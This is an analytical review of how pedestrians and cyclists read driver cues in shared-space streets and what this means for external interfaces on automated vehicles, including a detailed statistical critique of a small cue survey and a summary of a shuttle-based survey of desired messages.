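# Driver cues that pedestrians and cyclists expect in shared spaces, and how they inform external interfaces for automated vehicles

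## Shared spaces, driver cues and external interfaces

A shared space is a street or square where designers have removed most signs, kerbs and markings so that pedestrians, cyclists and drivers move slowly and work out among themselves who goes first. They do so partly by watching drivers, who can show that they are giving way by raising a hand, nodding or slowing early. An automated vehicle (AV) does all the driving in at least some conditions, so nobody on board needs to watch the road and some of these cues are lost. Engineers have proposed replacing them with external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs), which use lights, displays, projections or sounds to tell people nearby what the vehicle is doing or will do.

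### Origins and design

*Autonomous Vehicles Drive into Shared Spaces* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of shared space to the Dutch traffic engineer Hans Monderman in the 1970s. According to Hammond and Musselwhite's study of a British scheme, *The attitudes, perceptions and concerns of pedestrians and vulnerable road users*, Monderman applied the principles of the woonerf, a Dutch design for residential streets, to streets with quite different levels of traffic. The best-known Dutch site is the Laweiplein in Drachten, where an open square with a roundabout replaced traffic lights. Sites in other countries include the Skvallertorget in Norrköping, Sweden, and Exhibition Road in London.

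No single definition covers all shared spaces. In guidance it has since suspended, the UK Department for Transport wrote of improving pedestrian movement and comfort by "reducing the dominance of motor vehicles". The literature review *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Automated Vehicles in Shared Spaces* (Brill, Payre and colleagues, 2023) found no agreed definition and used three types from the British highway engineers' institution. A pedestrian prioritised street has no well-defined carriageway and usually has a level surface. An informal street keeps a carriageway but loses some or all of its signals and zebra crossings. An enhanced street keeps its signals or give-way markings and loses only its clutter, so it barely counts as a shared space. Behaviour in a street with no carriageway may not carry over to one with traffic lights, so readers of the research need to know which type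 was studied.

Designers deliberately remove priority rules from shared spaces. According to Hammond and Musselwhite, their reasoning draws on risk homeostasis, the theory that people adjust their behaviour to keep risk at a level they find comfortable. A driver who cannot tell who has priority feels less safe, slows down and looks at other people. But the theory concerns risk to oneself, whereas drivers mostly impose risk on others and tend to underestimate it. It also doesn't specify when a street becomes too confusing for caution to compensate, and some people may avoid such a street.

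How people behave in shared spaces seems to depend on how much traffic there is. Li and colleagues cite research in which drivers in shared spaces slowed and gave way more often, and cyclists began to use hand signals. In video research summarised by Brill and colleagues, pedestrians on Exhibition Road accepted shorter gaps in traffic after the redesign and appeared more at ease. In Elwick Square in Ashford, Kent, which carries many vehicles as well as many pedestrians, observers instead found that the pedestrian gave way in 72% of encounters with vehicles, and that almost one pedestrian in five hurried across. An AV designer therefore cannot assume that people in a shared space expect a car to slow or stop to let them go first.

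### The objection from people who cannot see the driver

In a shared space, blind and partially sighted people lose the kerb, which the British charity Guide Dogs describes as a vital clue to where a person is in the road. They are also excluded from any negotiation that depends on sight. Sarah Lambert of the Royal National Institute of Blind People (RNIB) made this point when she welcomed the decision to reverse the Exhibition Road scheme, asking how such a street could be safe for someone unable to meet a driver's eye or see what is approaching. Older people have a related difficulty, since some see poorly and others watch their own step rather than the road ahead. Cyclists make the same mistake as drivers in expecting eye contact. *Safe Crossings for Blind Pedestrians* (2026), from the European Guide Dog Federation, warns that a rider approaching a crossing may count on it from someone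 who cannot return it.

Some people avoid shared spaces altogether. Lord Holmes's *Accidents by Design* (2015) found that 63% of respondents had had a negative experience of shared space and 35% actively avoided it. These percentages should not be taken to represent the general public. Road Safety GB's *Shared spaces cause ‘confusion, chaos and catastrophe’* (2015) records that the survey ran online and drew 614 completed questionnaires, and Holmes, who is blind, was calling for a moratorium on such schemes. In RNIB's *In My Way* (2025), 70% of 1,197 blind and partially sighted people said they avoid paths that they have to share with cyclists or e-scooters, although the question was about paths rather than shared-space streets and the respondents had selected themselves. Avoidance also makes accident figures harder to interpret, since a street may have fewer accidents partly because the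 people most at risk no longer use it.

Supporters point to reports of fewer accidents, lower speeds and smoother flow. They also dispute the term itself. In PoliticsHome's *Why did the blind man cross the road?*, Holmes wrote that professionals increasingly met his campaign by asserting that "shared space" was no longer a useful term. A more practical reply is to change the details of the design. Widemarsh Street in Hereford, a city with a national college for the blind, reopened in December 2010 to a scheme whose designers included Ben Hamilton-Baillie, the leading British advocate of shared space. It has a low kerb in a contrasting grey granite and four flush crossing points marked with steel studs. Such a kerb restores the navigation clue, but it does not help a person who cannot see whether the driver is waving them on. An eHMI that works only by light would not help that person either.

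The British government sided partly with the objectors. In July 2018 it recommended that local authorities pause new schemes with a level surface. Two ministers, Malthouse and Ghani (2018), then narrowed the request in *Shared space schemes*, a letter to councils. They limited the pause to places with a lot of foot and vehicle traffic, such as high streets, and excluded quiet residential streets and schemes that only remove signs or signals. The pause was "still the position" in July 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Shared Spaces* (2025). Existing shared spaces remain open, and automated vehicles are likely to meet people in them. Brill and colleagues note that developers often introduce small automated "pods", which rarely exceed 20 mph, on university campuses and in city centres.

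### Eight cues and their ambiguities

Drivers communicate with people outside the car in eight main ways, and Li and colleagues asked road users which of these they expect. *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest source on what each can mean in traffic. It collects behaviours that earlier researchers observed and the purposes those researchers inferred.

Hand gestures are the most flexible cue. An open hand with the palm up offers the other person the right to go first, and a raised hand means thanks. A driver who waves someone on is also indicating that they will go second. Pedestrians use their hands too, waving towards a driver to show that they want to cross. But in a busy square, two pedestrians and a cyclist may all see a driver's wave and each think it is meant for them.

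Observers have interpreted eye contact both as a sign that the driver is aware of someone and as a sign that the driver will yield, but a driver who is aware of someone may not yield. Markkula and colleagues describe a tactic in which a driver notices a pedestrian and then avoids looking again, to make clear that the car will not stop.

A driver's nod can acknowledge a person, invite them to go or thank them. It is a small movement behind glass, and reflections or darkness easily hide it. Unless the car is also slowing, it is hard to tell an acknowledgement from an invitation.

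Researchers have recorded drivers flashing their headlights both to show that they will go first and to let someone else go first. A pedestrian who mistakes the first meaning for the second could step out in front of a car that is not going to stop. On open roads, drivers also flash at a slower vehicle ahead to make it speed up or move over.

A turn signal comes closest to having one fixed meaning, the direction the vehicle will take. It doesn't show when the vehicle will turn or whether it will wait for anyone. Even the direction is less clear where there are no lanes. At Seven Dials, a shared space in London where seven streets meet, a left signal could refer to more than one exit.

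Brake lights show that a driver is braking, but because they are at the back of the car, only a cyclist following behind can use them, not a pedestrian about to cross in front. They also don't show why the driver is braking.

A horn gets attention but doesn't show why the driver used it. The driver may be warning of danger or rebuking someone for moving into a space the driver meant to take. The horn's meaning also depends on local custom. On Indian roads, a short honk routinely means only "I am here", and many lorries carry the words "Horn Please" on the back, whereas people in much of northern Europe tend to hear a horn as a reproach.

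Finally, a vehicle's movement is a cue whether or not the driver intends it as one. Researchers have interpreted early, clearly visible slowing as yielding, and speeding up or holding speed and course as a claim to go first. But a driver may slow for another reason, such as a parking space or a different pedestrian, and at the low speeds of a shared space, changes in speed are small and harder to read.

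### Explicit and implicit cues

Researchers commonly divide these cues into explicit and implicit. An explicit cue is a signal that someone makes to communicate, such as a wave or a turn signal. An implicit cue is information in the vehicle's movement, such as slowing, stopping short or shifting sideways. Li and colleagues classify seven of the eight cues, including eye contact, as explicit and only vehicle movement as implicit.

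Markkula and colleagues draw the line differently, because an observer cannot see what another road user intends. They look at what a behaviour does. It may achieve something for the person who performs it, by determining how that person moves or what that person perceives. It may also inform others, by signalling the person's movement or perception, by requesting movement or perception from someone else, or by expressing appreciation or annoyance. The two definitions are then:

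- implicit communication = the behaviour affects the person's own movement or perception, and it also signals or requests something;
- explicit communication = the behaviour signals or requests something, and it does not affect the person's own movement or perception.

Braking for a pedestrian is an implicit cue because it both slows the car and shows an intention to yield. A wave and a brake light are explicit cues because they do not affect the car's motion, although a driver who presses the brake pedal may not intend to communicate.

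The two schemes classify looking differently. A driver turns towards a pedestrian to see them, and the pedestrian, watching the head turn, learns that the driver has probably seen them. The second scheme treats this as implicit because the same act both perceives and signals. "Eye contact" may not be an accurate name for it. *The practical organisation of space, interaction, and communication* (Smith, 2017) analysed five hours of video from Seven Dials and found that pedestrians made their attention visible with the head and body more than with the eyes. One man held his head towards an approaching van for several steps, curved out of its path and quickened his pace for two strides, in a way the driver could hardly miss. Smith did not offer these cases as representative, and they show pedestrians signalling to drivers rather than the reverse. Still, they suggest that much of what people report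 as eye contact is the visible direction of someone's attention.

A driver's turned head is fairly good evidence that the driver has seen a pedestrian, because drivers turn their heads to see. A lamp on an automated vehicle that lights up to mean "I have detected you" has no such natural connection with detection, so the pedestrian has to trust that the software controlling it is right.

### What an automated vehicle keeps

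Without a driver, an AV cannot offer hand gestures, head nods or eye contact. If somebody is sitting in the driver's seat, these cues may be misleading, because that person may look straight at a pedestrian while having no part in what the car does next. The AV can still give the other five cues through its headlights, turn signals, brake lights, horn and movement.

An automated vehicle (AV) has no visible equivalent of a driver looking at someone. Markkula and colleagues point out that AV sensors do not usually turn towards what they are sensing, so people cannot tell what that is by watching them. This leaves movement as the AV's only implicit communication, and a pedestrian can see that the vehicle is slowing but not whether it is slowing for them.

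Existing eHMI designs are meant to fill these gaps. Some display text or symbols on the bodywork or windscreen. Others project markings onto the road, such as the path the vehicle is about to follow. Some use a light strip or a single light spot whose colour or pattern has an assigned meaning. Anthropomorphic designs imitate a person. For example, Li and colleagues propose showing a waving hand on the windscreen when the vehicle yields, and a thumbs up for thanks. Sound and speech can convey the same messages to people who cannot see the visual signals.

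Researchers disagree about how much AVs need external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs). Li and colleagues argue that shared spaces need them more than ordinary roads do, because road users there negotiate priority. Markkula and colleagues read the early experiments as suggesting that pedestrians interpret an AV in much the same way as a conventional car, though people say they like the added signals and may understand more with them when some negotiation is necessary. Brill and colleagues found little research on eHMIs in shared spaces, and they relay a warning that people who encounter such a signal repeatedly may come to over-rely on it, acting without checking whether the vehicle's movement matches.

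Designers have to decide which lost driver cues need replacing, and with what, since the loss of a cue is not sufficient reason to build a substitute. A thank-you may matter for courtesy but very little for safety. An invitation to cross matters more, but it is riskier to automate because the vehicle would be directing a person into a space where a cyclist may be coming from the other side.

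## Asking road users which driver cues they expect

Li and colleagues used an online questionnaire to find out which cues road users expect from human drivers, and took the answers as a guide to what a driverless car would have to supply. Only 31 people took part, but other researchers have cited the survey fairly often. Its library record at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology lists 42 citations in the Scopus database.

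### The questionnaire

The respondents, 20 men and 11 women aged 24 to 59, came from Europe and mainly from Germany, and most already knew what a shared space was. A public video of Sonnenfelsplatz, a shared-space square in Graz, Austria, showed them the kind of traffic in question and helped them recall their own experience. They then answered three questions:

- As a driver, how do you intend to convey information to pedestrians and cyclists?
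- As a pedestrian, how do you expect the driver to convey information to you?
- As a cyclist, how do you expect the driver to do so?

Each question offered the eight driver cues and a ninth option, "no communication". Respondents could tick as many as they liked, and they explained in their own words what information each ticked cue would convey. Li and colleagues discarded the driver answers of four people without a licence and the cyclist answers of two people who do not cycle. That left 27 drivers, 31 pedestrians and 29 cyclists, who are mostly the same people answering in different roles.

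### Overall rankings

The table lists the options by how often respondents chose them, most frequent first.

| Place | Drivers | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hand gesture | Hand gesture | Turn signal |
| 2 | Eye contact | Head nod | Hand gesture |
| 3 | Head nod | Eye contact | Eye contact |
| 4 | Turn signal | Turn signal | Car movement |
| 5 | Car movement | Car movement | Head nod |
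| 6 | Headlight flashing | Headlight flashing | Brake light |
| 7 | Horn | Brake light | Horn |
| 8 | Brake light | No communication | Headlight flashing |
| 9 | No communication | Horn | No communication |

Li and colleagues found that drivers and pedestrians ranked the same three cues highest, all of which come from the driver's body. Both groups chose these cues significantly more often than car movement, the horn or the brake light. Pedestrians ranked the horn last, below the option of no communication.

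Cyclists put the turn signal first, which Li and colleagues tentatively attribute to their higher speed and the need to keep their balance. Hand gesture and eye contact stay in the cyclists' top three. Li and colleagues also stress that cyclists expected car movement more than the others did, but it ranks only one place higher, fourth instead of fifth. The head nod changes more, dropping to fifth.

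### Results by purpose

A list of favourite cues doesn't show what people want each cue for. Li and colleagues therefore sorted the written explanations into three categories:

- Category A, showing intention: the driver indicates what the car is doing or will do, as in "I'm stopping", "I want to turn left" or "I will go".
- Category B, warning: the driver alerts someone to danger.
- Category C, helping the other person decide: the driver makes a suggestion such as "you go first", or says thank you.

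Within each category, they ranked the eight cues by how often respondents chose them. In the next table, 8 marks the most chosen cue and 1 the least chosen. Tied cues each get the average of their ranks, so two cues tied for last each get 1.5. D, P and C stand for driver, pedestrian and cyclist.

| Cue | A: D | A: P | A: C | B: D | B: P | B: C | C: D | C: P | C: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
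| Headlight flashing | 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Turn signal | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Brake light | 4.5 | 6 | 7 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Horn | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Car movement | 7 | 7 | 6 | 3.5 | 7 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Hand gesture | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Eye contact | 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 8 | 7.5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
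| Head nod | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

For showing intention, the turn signal ranks first in every role and car movement ranks second or third. Hand gesture, the overall favourite of drivers and pedestrians, ranks in the middle or near the bottom. Its overall position comes largely from category C, handing over priority, where it ranks first in every role, followed by the head nod and eye contact. A designer who used only the overall ranking might therefore choose a hand gesture for every message, including those about what the car will do, for which the answers favour turn signals and movement.

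Both categories are rather broad for that purpose, though. Category A includes turning, so the turn signal was likely to rank high in it whatever people thought about yielding. Category C combines "you go first" with "thanks", so the ranks don't show how much of the hand gesture's lead comes from its use as thanks.

Pedestrians ranked the brake light third for showing intention, ahead of eye contact, which is also puzzling because someone about to cross in front of a car can't see its brake lights. They may have pictured themselves behind the car, or ticked "brake light" when they meant braking. A tick-box survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and designers shouldn't take the answer as a request for a front brake light.

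### The nine correlations

To measure how closely the roles agree, Li and colleagues calculated Spearman's rank correlation (*r*ₛ) for each pair of roles in each category. The coefficient is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they have no consistent relation and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The *p*-value is the probability of a coefficient at least that far from zero if there were no underlying relation.

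| Pair of roles | A: intention | B: warning | C: helping decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver and pedestrian | 0.804 (*p* = 0.016) | −0.312 (*p* = 0.452) | 0.994 (*p* < 0.0001) |
| Driver and cyclist | 0.578 (*p* = 0.134) | −0.308 (*p* = 0.458) | 0.897 (*p* = 0.003) |
| Pedestrian and cyclist | 0.668 (*p* = 0.070) | 0.875 (*p* = 0.004) | 0.892 (*p* = 0.003) |

The driver–cyclist coefficient in category C shows how the calculation works. It starts from the difference *d* between the two ranks of each cue.

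| Cue | Driver | Cyclist | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlight flashing | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Turn signal | 3.5 | 4.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Brake light | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Horn | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Car movement | 3.5 | 4.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Hand gesture | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Eye contact | 6 | 7 | −1 | 1 |
| Head nod | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences sum to 8.5. With *n* = 8 cues, the simple formula gives

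*r*ₛ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 8.5) / (8 × 63) = 1 − 51/504 = 0.899.

This formula is exact only when no cues tie. Eight untied ranks have squared deviations from their mean that add up to 42, and each tied pair lowers that sum by 0.5. The driver ranks contain two tied pairs, which makes 41, and the cyclist ranks contain one, which makes 41.5. The corrected coefficient is

*r*ₛ = (41 + 41.5 − 8.5) / (2 × √(41 × 41.5)) = 74 / 82.5 = 0.897,

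which is the published value. The other eight coefficients also follow from the ranks above when one corrects for ties.

Agreement is strongest in category C, where all three coefficients are close to 0.9 or higher. In category A, only drivers and pedestrians agree significantly. In category B, pedestrians and cyclists agree with each other but not with drivers.

### The mismatch over warnings

As drivers, respondents would warn people mainly with the horn, followed by the turn signal, headlights and brake light. As pedestrians and cyclists, they expected eye contact and car movement. Most respondents answered in all three roles, so largely the same people gave different answers depending on their role, and the mismatch cannot be simply a disagreement between motorists and other road users.

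Li and colleagues do not explain why. The most likely reason is that drivers and pedestrians were picturing different problems. A driver who wants to warn somebody can use a horn to reach a person who may be looking the other way. A pedestrian imagining the same encounter is probably already looking at the car and wants to know whether it is dangerous. They could judge this by seeing that the driver is looking elsewhere or that the car isn't slowing, neither of which is a warning sent by the driver. Manners may also matter, since people who hear a horn as a reproach may be reluctant to say that they expect one.

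If this is right, the result gives no reason to remove the horn from an AV. Eye contact cannot warn a pedestrian who is blind or looking at a phone. The answers suggest that people watch both the driver and the car for signs of danger, and that with an AV they can watch only the car.

The evidence for the mismatch is also thin. Coefficients of about −0.3 with *p*-values around 0.45 do not establish that drivers order the cues differently from other road users. Unrelated rankings would often produce such values, and with only eight cues, the values are also compatible with moderate agreement. The pedestrian ranks for warnings have only four distinct values, and four cues share one rank. Counts of 0, 1, 2 and 3 could produce that pattern, so one or two more answers might have changed the order.

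### Weaknesses in the survey

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and that they ran no trials with real AVs. Even if the 31 respondents had been a random sample, a cue chosen by half of them would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, and the sample was not random. Nobody was under 24 or over 59, so the survey missed children and most older people, and critics of shared space worry about the safety of both groups. The paper also does not mention any blind or partially sighted respondents. They would have found few cues to choose, because the horn is the only one on the list meant to be heard.

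For the overall rankings, Li and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, corrected for multiple comparisons, to decide whether respondents chose one cue significantly more often than another. The test is poorly suited to these data because it assumes independent answers, as if different groups of people had judged hand gestures and car movement, whereas each respondent could tick both.

Suppose, for example, that 20 of 31 pedestrians tick hand gesture and 12 tick car movement. Fisher's test gives *p* = 0.07 however many people ticked both. McNemar's test, which is designed for paired answers, uses only the people who ticked one cue and not the other. If all 12 who ticked movement had also ticked gesture, eight people would have ticked only gesture and nobody only movement, and *p* would be 0.008. If just one person had ticked both, the split would be 19 to 11 and *p* would be 0.20. The same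 totals can therefore reflect a clear preference or hardly any, so the published stars may overstate the significance of some differences and understate that of others.

It is also unclear whether the totals in the charts count people or mentions. The axis runs to 50 selections, although no question had more than 31 respondents. The axis may be longer than it needs to be, or a respondent who would wave both to give way and to say thank you may have been counted twice. The key to the charts misprints the threshold for one star as *p* < 0.5. The next threshold is 0.01, so 0.05 was intended. Li's (2025) dissertation, *Designing Communication for Automated Vehicles in Urban Traffic*, includes the survey as a chapter and reprints the key with the same error.

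A different problem with the correlations is that their sample size is the number of cues, which is only eight. Recruiting more people would make each rank more reliable but would not change that number. With eight items, a coefficient has to reach about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, which is the main reason why 0.804 counts as agreement in category A and 0.668 does not. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 0.96 for the driver–pedestrian coefficient of 0.804, and from −0.2 to 0.9 for the driver–cyclist coefficient of 0.578. These intervals overlap almost entirely, so the survey cannot show that drivers agree with pedestrians about intention more than they agree with cyclists. The *p*-values are also not adjusted for the nine tests. Under the strictest common correction, which divides 0.05 by nine, the driver–pedestrian result in category A would no longer be significant, but the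 other four significant results still would be.

Ties add to the problem, because a single changed answer can break a tie and shift several ranks at once. The paper's text and plotted ranks also differ in category A. The text lists eye contact among the cyclists' leading cues, but in the plot the brake light holds that position, with a rank of 7 against 3.5 for eye contact. The published coefficients match the plotted ranks. If the text were right and the two ranks were swapped, the driver–cyclist coefficient would rise from 0.578 to 0.708 and just become significant, and the paper's contrast between pedestrians and cyclists would look quite different.

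Finally, high agreement between roles means less when the same people answer in both. Someone who thinks of a wave as the natural way to give priority will probably say so both as a driver and as a pedestrian. The coefficient of 0.994 in category C shows that respondents were consistent, but only separate groups could show whether drivers in general do what pedestrians in general expect.

Hand gestures, nods and eye contact are the leading cues for giving way and thanking in every role, and this pattern is regular enough that small errors would not overturn it. The special position of cyclists and the mismatch over warnings are better treated as hypotheses.

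### Later surveys

No later survey repeats the full question with a larger sample, though other researchers have asked about parts of it. Li reprints the 2021 results with the same caveat about sample size, then examines how human drivers respond to an approaching automated vehicle on a narrowed road.

The closest study is *Tour de Interaction* (2022), an online survey of 383 cyclists about their encounters with drivers. They relied mainly on eye contact and hand gestures to exchange awareness, intent and appreciation. This seems to contradict the other survey, with a sample one-thirteenth the size, in which cyclists put the turn signal first. But the two surveys asked different questions. *Tour de Interaction* covers communication in both directions, including the cyclist's own gestures, and is not confined to shared spaces. Both surveys find that gestures and eye contact matter to cyclists,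 but the turn signal's first place lacks support, so designers should be cautious about relying on it.

More studies have examined eye contact alone. *Crossing the street in front of an autonomous vehicle* (Sahaï, Labeye and colleagues) reports separate experiments with pedestrians, cyclists and kick-scooter users on how they would seek visual contact with the person sitting in an AV. *Cross-national differences in drivers' eye contact and traffic violations* (de Winter, Onkhar and Dodou, 2025) reports a survey of 3,857 people in 20 countries about eye contact between drivers at a busy roundabout. Countries differed more in drivers' reasons for making or avoiding eye contact than in how often drivers said they made it. Mexican drivers tended to avoid it to reduce tension, but also often reported using it to assert their right of way. In richer countries such as the United States, drivers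 often considered it unnecessary.

That finding concerns drivers looking at other drivers, so it doesn't apply directly to pedestrians. It does show that when respondents tick "eye contact", their answer reveals little about what the look is supposed to mean. It is also a reason not to assume that answers from a mainly German sample hold elsewhere.

Most surveys set in shared spaces have not asked pedestrians and cyclists which cues they expect from drivers. *Factors influencing the perception of safety for pedestrians and cyclists through interactions* (2024), for example, surveyed 254 pedestrians and cyclists in Britain and Australia about how safe they would feel in front of an AV with or without an eHMI.

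### Designing a better survey

The question needs careful wording because "expect" can mean either predict or want. A pedestrian may predict that a driver will flash the headlights but wish the driver would wave. An eHMI designer needs both answers, because the prediction shows which cues people are used to and will look for, and the wish shows which cues they find helpful. A third question, which cue they would wait for before stepping out, is more directly relevant to safety.

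The questionnaire should then describe a particular encounter instead of asking about shared spaces in general. One item could read, "You are walking across a square. A car is coming slowly from your left, and the driver wants to let you go first. How likely is the driver to do each of the following?" Separate items would cover drivers who intend to go first, turn, warn the respondent or thank them. Specifying the message in advance avoids having to sort free-text answers into categories afterwards. It also prevents answers about yielding from being mixed with those about turning, or invitations with thanks. Each scene should make clear where respondents are standing, so that they do not select a lamp they could not see.

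Tick boxes record whether a cue came to mind. Rating each cue, say from "never" to "always", also records how strongly people expect it and produces fewer ties between cues. De Winter and colleagues used five-point scales followed by an open question about the reasons, which revealed the conflicting uses of eye contact.

Ratings of single cues don't show how people respond to combinations, and drivers rarely use one cue alone. They slow down and wave, or nod while the car creeps forward. Researchers can study combinations by showing respondents short clips with randomly varied cues and asking what they would do. *Perceptions of safety, fairness and risk in road spaces shared by pedestrians* (2026) applied this kind of randomised design to street layouts, testing with 1,600 people how changes such as added signage affected their perceptions. The sample was nationally representative of Ireland,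 according to *Perceptions of safety and fairness in road spaces shared by pedestrians, cyclists* (2026), a summary by the study's publisher, ESRI. The same method could show whether a wave changes what people would do when the car is already visibly slowing, which is close to the question an eHMI designer has to answer.

Each respondent should answer in one role only, or the analysis should account for people who answer in more than one. Separate groups require more respondents. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% of pedestrians and 35% of cyclists choosing a cue, researchers need about 170 people in each group, and more if they compare many cues. Samples of this size are feasible. *Exploring road users’ view towards the concept of sharing road space*, an online survey in Australia and Britain, obtained valid responses from 266 pedestrians, 183 drivers and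 108 cyclists. Cyclists are evidently the hardest to recruit, so researchers should set a quota for them, as well as for older people and for blind and partially sighted people. The survey should also offer an accessible version of the scenes and include engine noise, tyre noise and speech among the answer options.

If the survey includes written answers, the people who code them should not know each respondent's role or country. De Winter and colleagues had one member of their team code 600 answers from Mexico, the United States and the Netherlands, listed alphabetically with the country removed. A second, independent coder would have shown how much the categories depend on who does the coding. The team compared Mexico with the United States using Fisher's exact test, which is suitable because the respondents in the two countries are different people. They lowered the significance threshold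 from 0.05 to 0.0033 to account for the 15 categories.

When the same people rate several cues, the analysis has to keep each person's answers together. McNemar's test does this for two tick boxes. For ratings of many cues, a regression model with a term for each respondent can also adjust for people who rate everything highly. The report should give the number of people who chose each cue, with a margin of error, before any ranks or correlations, because a difference of one rank could mean a lead of one vote or twenty.

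Researchers can also run the survey alongside observation of a real site. *Pedestrians perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing* combined a survey of 267 people with observations of 330 encounters or passers-by around automated shuttle pods in a London shared space. For a cue survey, researchers could film encounters with ordinary cars and ask the pedestrians involved, a minute or two later, what they had been looking at.

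## Asking people what a driverless vehicle should tell them

When Li and colleagues asked which cues people expect from a driver, respondents could answer from habit, since everyone has seen a driver wave. They have no such habit to draw on for a driverless vehicle. A driver chooses a message and its form together by waving, but the designer of an AV first chooses a message, such as "I am stopping", and then a modality, the form in which it arrives, such as light, text, sound or speech. The message can also be something no driver sends, such as the vehicle's exact speed. Researchers have therefore asked people what they want to know and, separately, how they want to receive it.

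### A survey beside the shuttles

The main evidence for shared spaces comes from people who had already met driverless shuttles in the street. In *What externally presented information do VRUs require* (VRUs are vulnerable road users, here pedestrians and cyclists), Merat, Louw and colleagues (2018) questioned 664 people during public demonstrations of small automated buses between November 2014 and February 2016. They questioned 204 people in La Rochelle, France, 145 in Lausanne, Switzerland, and 315 in Trikala, Greece. The shuttles travelled at about 10 km/h.

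Every respondent had ridden in a shuttle at least once, and 82% had interacted with one between one and five times. Merat and colleagues wanted respondents with this experience because earlier research had found that people's ratings of a system before they use it do not reliably predict whether they accept it afterwards. Only 17% of respondents described themselves as among the first to try new technology.

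The shuttles ran for 2.6 km on the main road network in La Rochelle, along a former bus lane in the city centre in Trikala, and across a largely pedestrian university campus in Lausanne. To ask the same question at all three sites, the researchers showed people two photographs from the La Rochelle route, one with a marked lane for the shuttle and one without. People in Trikala, whose own shuttle had a dedicated lane, therefore judged shared space from a photograph of a street in La Rochelle.

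### Safety and priority without markings

Respondents rated how safe they would feel near the shuttle compared with a manually driven vehicle. The mean was 1.80 without road markings and 2.03 with them. The difference was significant in each city, but the effect size (the average change divided by the spread of individual changes) was 0.56 on the Lausanne campus, 0.31 in La Rochelle and only 0.13 in Trikala. A marked lane therefore reassured people moderately in Lausanne and hardly at all in Trikala.

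More respondents also thought the shuttle should go first where there was a marked lane, while on an unmarked street they gave themselves priority. Respondents in Trikala agreed about the unmarked street but were divided about the marked lane.

Merat and colleagues warn of conflict if a shuttle does not honour the priority that pedestrians believe they have. Pedestrians have also blocked shuttles, which could not steer around obstacles. On a busy seaside promenade in Sardinia, some encounters ended in a standstill until one side gave up or the operator on board intervened. People who believe they have priority need an invitation to cross less than they need a sign that the shuttle is about to set off or cannot get past them. But this belief may not extend to ordinary traffic. In Elwick Square, which has many cars, pedestrians gave way in most encounters.

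### Which messages people rated highest

Respondents then rated the importance of five pieces of information on a five-point scale. All five are status messages, meaning signals about the vehicle itself.

| Message | Without markings | With markings | *p* for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it is turning | 4.00 | 3.80 | < 0.001 |
| Whether it is stopping | 3.99 | 3.88 | < 0.001 |
| Whether it has detected me | 3.93 | 3.87 | 0.056 |
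| Whether it is going to start moving | 3.88 | 3.84 | 0.162 |
| How fast it is going | 3.64 | 3.60 | 0.250 |

According to the paper's abstract, detection is the most important message, but in the pooled ratings it comes third without markings and second with them. *How do we study pedestrian interaction with Automated Vehicles* (Merat, Lee and colleagues, 2019) repeats the claim that the 664 respondents rated detection highest. A designer who relied on either summary might build a detection lamp first.

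The ratings suggest that people want to know about turning, stopping, detection and starting, and care less about speed. They do not establish that turning matters most, because the top three means lie within 0.07 of one another and each has a standard error of about 0.04. Merat and colleagues suggest that speed mattered less because the shuttles were slow and people could see that for themselves.

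The cities also differed in ways that the pooled means don't show. In La Rochelle, detection and turning were the most important messages, which may explain the abstract's claim. In Lausanne, every message except speed was important. In Trikala, no message stood out significantly, and because 47% of the respondents were from Trikala, its even ratings bring the pooled means closer together. Respondents in La Rochelle and Lausanne also wanted information more when there were no markings, while those in Trikala did not.

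Merat and colleagues tentatively link some of this to differences between northern and southern Europe in how far people obey traffic rules. They also suggest that people in Trikala wanted as much information as possible because its streets were complicated. The survey cannot separate these explanations. The cities differed in route and language, and Lausanne's shuttle looked different from the other two. Ages also differed, with 52% of respondents in Lausanne between 18 and 24, compared with 13% in Trikala. The analysis adjusted for age and gender, but it could not adjust for the Lausanne shuttle running on a campus.

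Information that people rate highly does not necessarily need a new signal, since vehicles already have turn signals and people can often see a vehicle stopping. Nothing on an ordinary car shows that its sensors have detected someone, so detection may be the strongest candidate for a new signal even though it was not rated highest.

Cumbal, Gürdür Broo and Castellano (2025), in *Crowdsourcing eHMI Designs*, recruited 76 people from 14 European countries online and asked them to rank four types of information, with 1 as the best rank. The vehicle's awareness of the pedestrian averaged 1.92 and its intentions 1.93, so detection had no clear lead, as in the shuttle survey. The vehicle's general state came last at 3.45. Only six of the 76 were sure they had ever interacted with an AV, so the ranking mostly reflects imagined encounters.

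Participants also sketched their own designs. Many drew lights that projected a zebra crossing onto the road, or text that told pedestrians what to do. These are advice messages, which tell the other person how to act, and the shuttle survey had left them out. People evidently find them attractive, but Lee and Domeyer note in their *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions* that international guidance recommends against them.

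### Light, sound or text

Respondents to the shuttle survey also said how they wanted to receive each message. Their answers varied by city but not with road markings. The table lists the significant preferences that Merat and colleagues report, and a dash means they report none.

| Message | La Rochelle | Lausanne | Trikala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning | Light over sound | Light over sound | Light over sound |
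| Stopping | – | Light over sound | Light over speech |
| Detection | Sound over light | Light over sound | Sound over light |
| Starting to move | Sound over light | – | Sound over light |
| Speed | – | Text | – |

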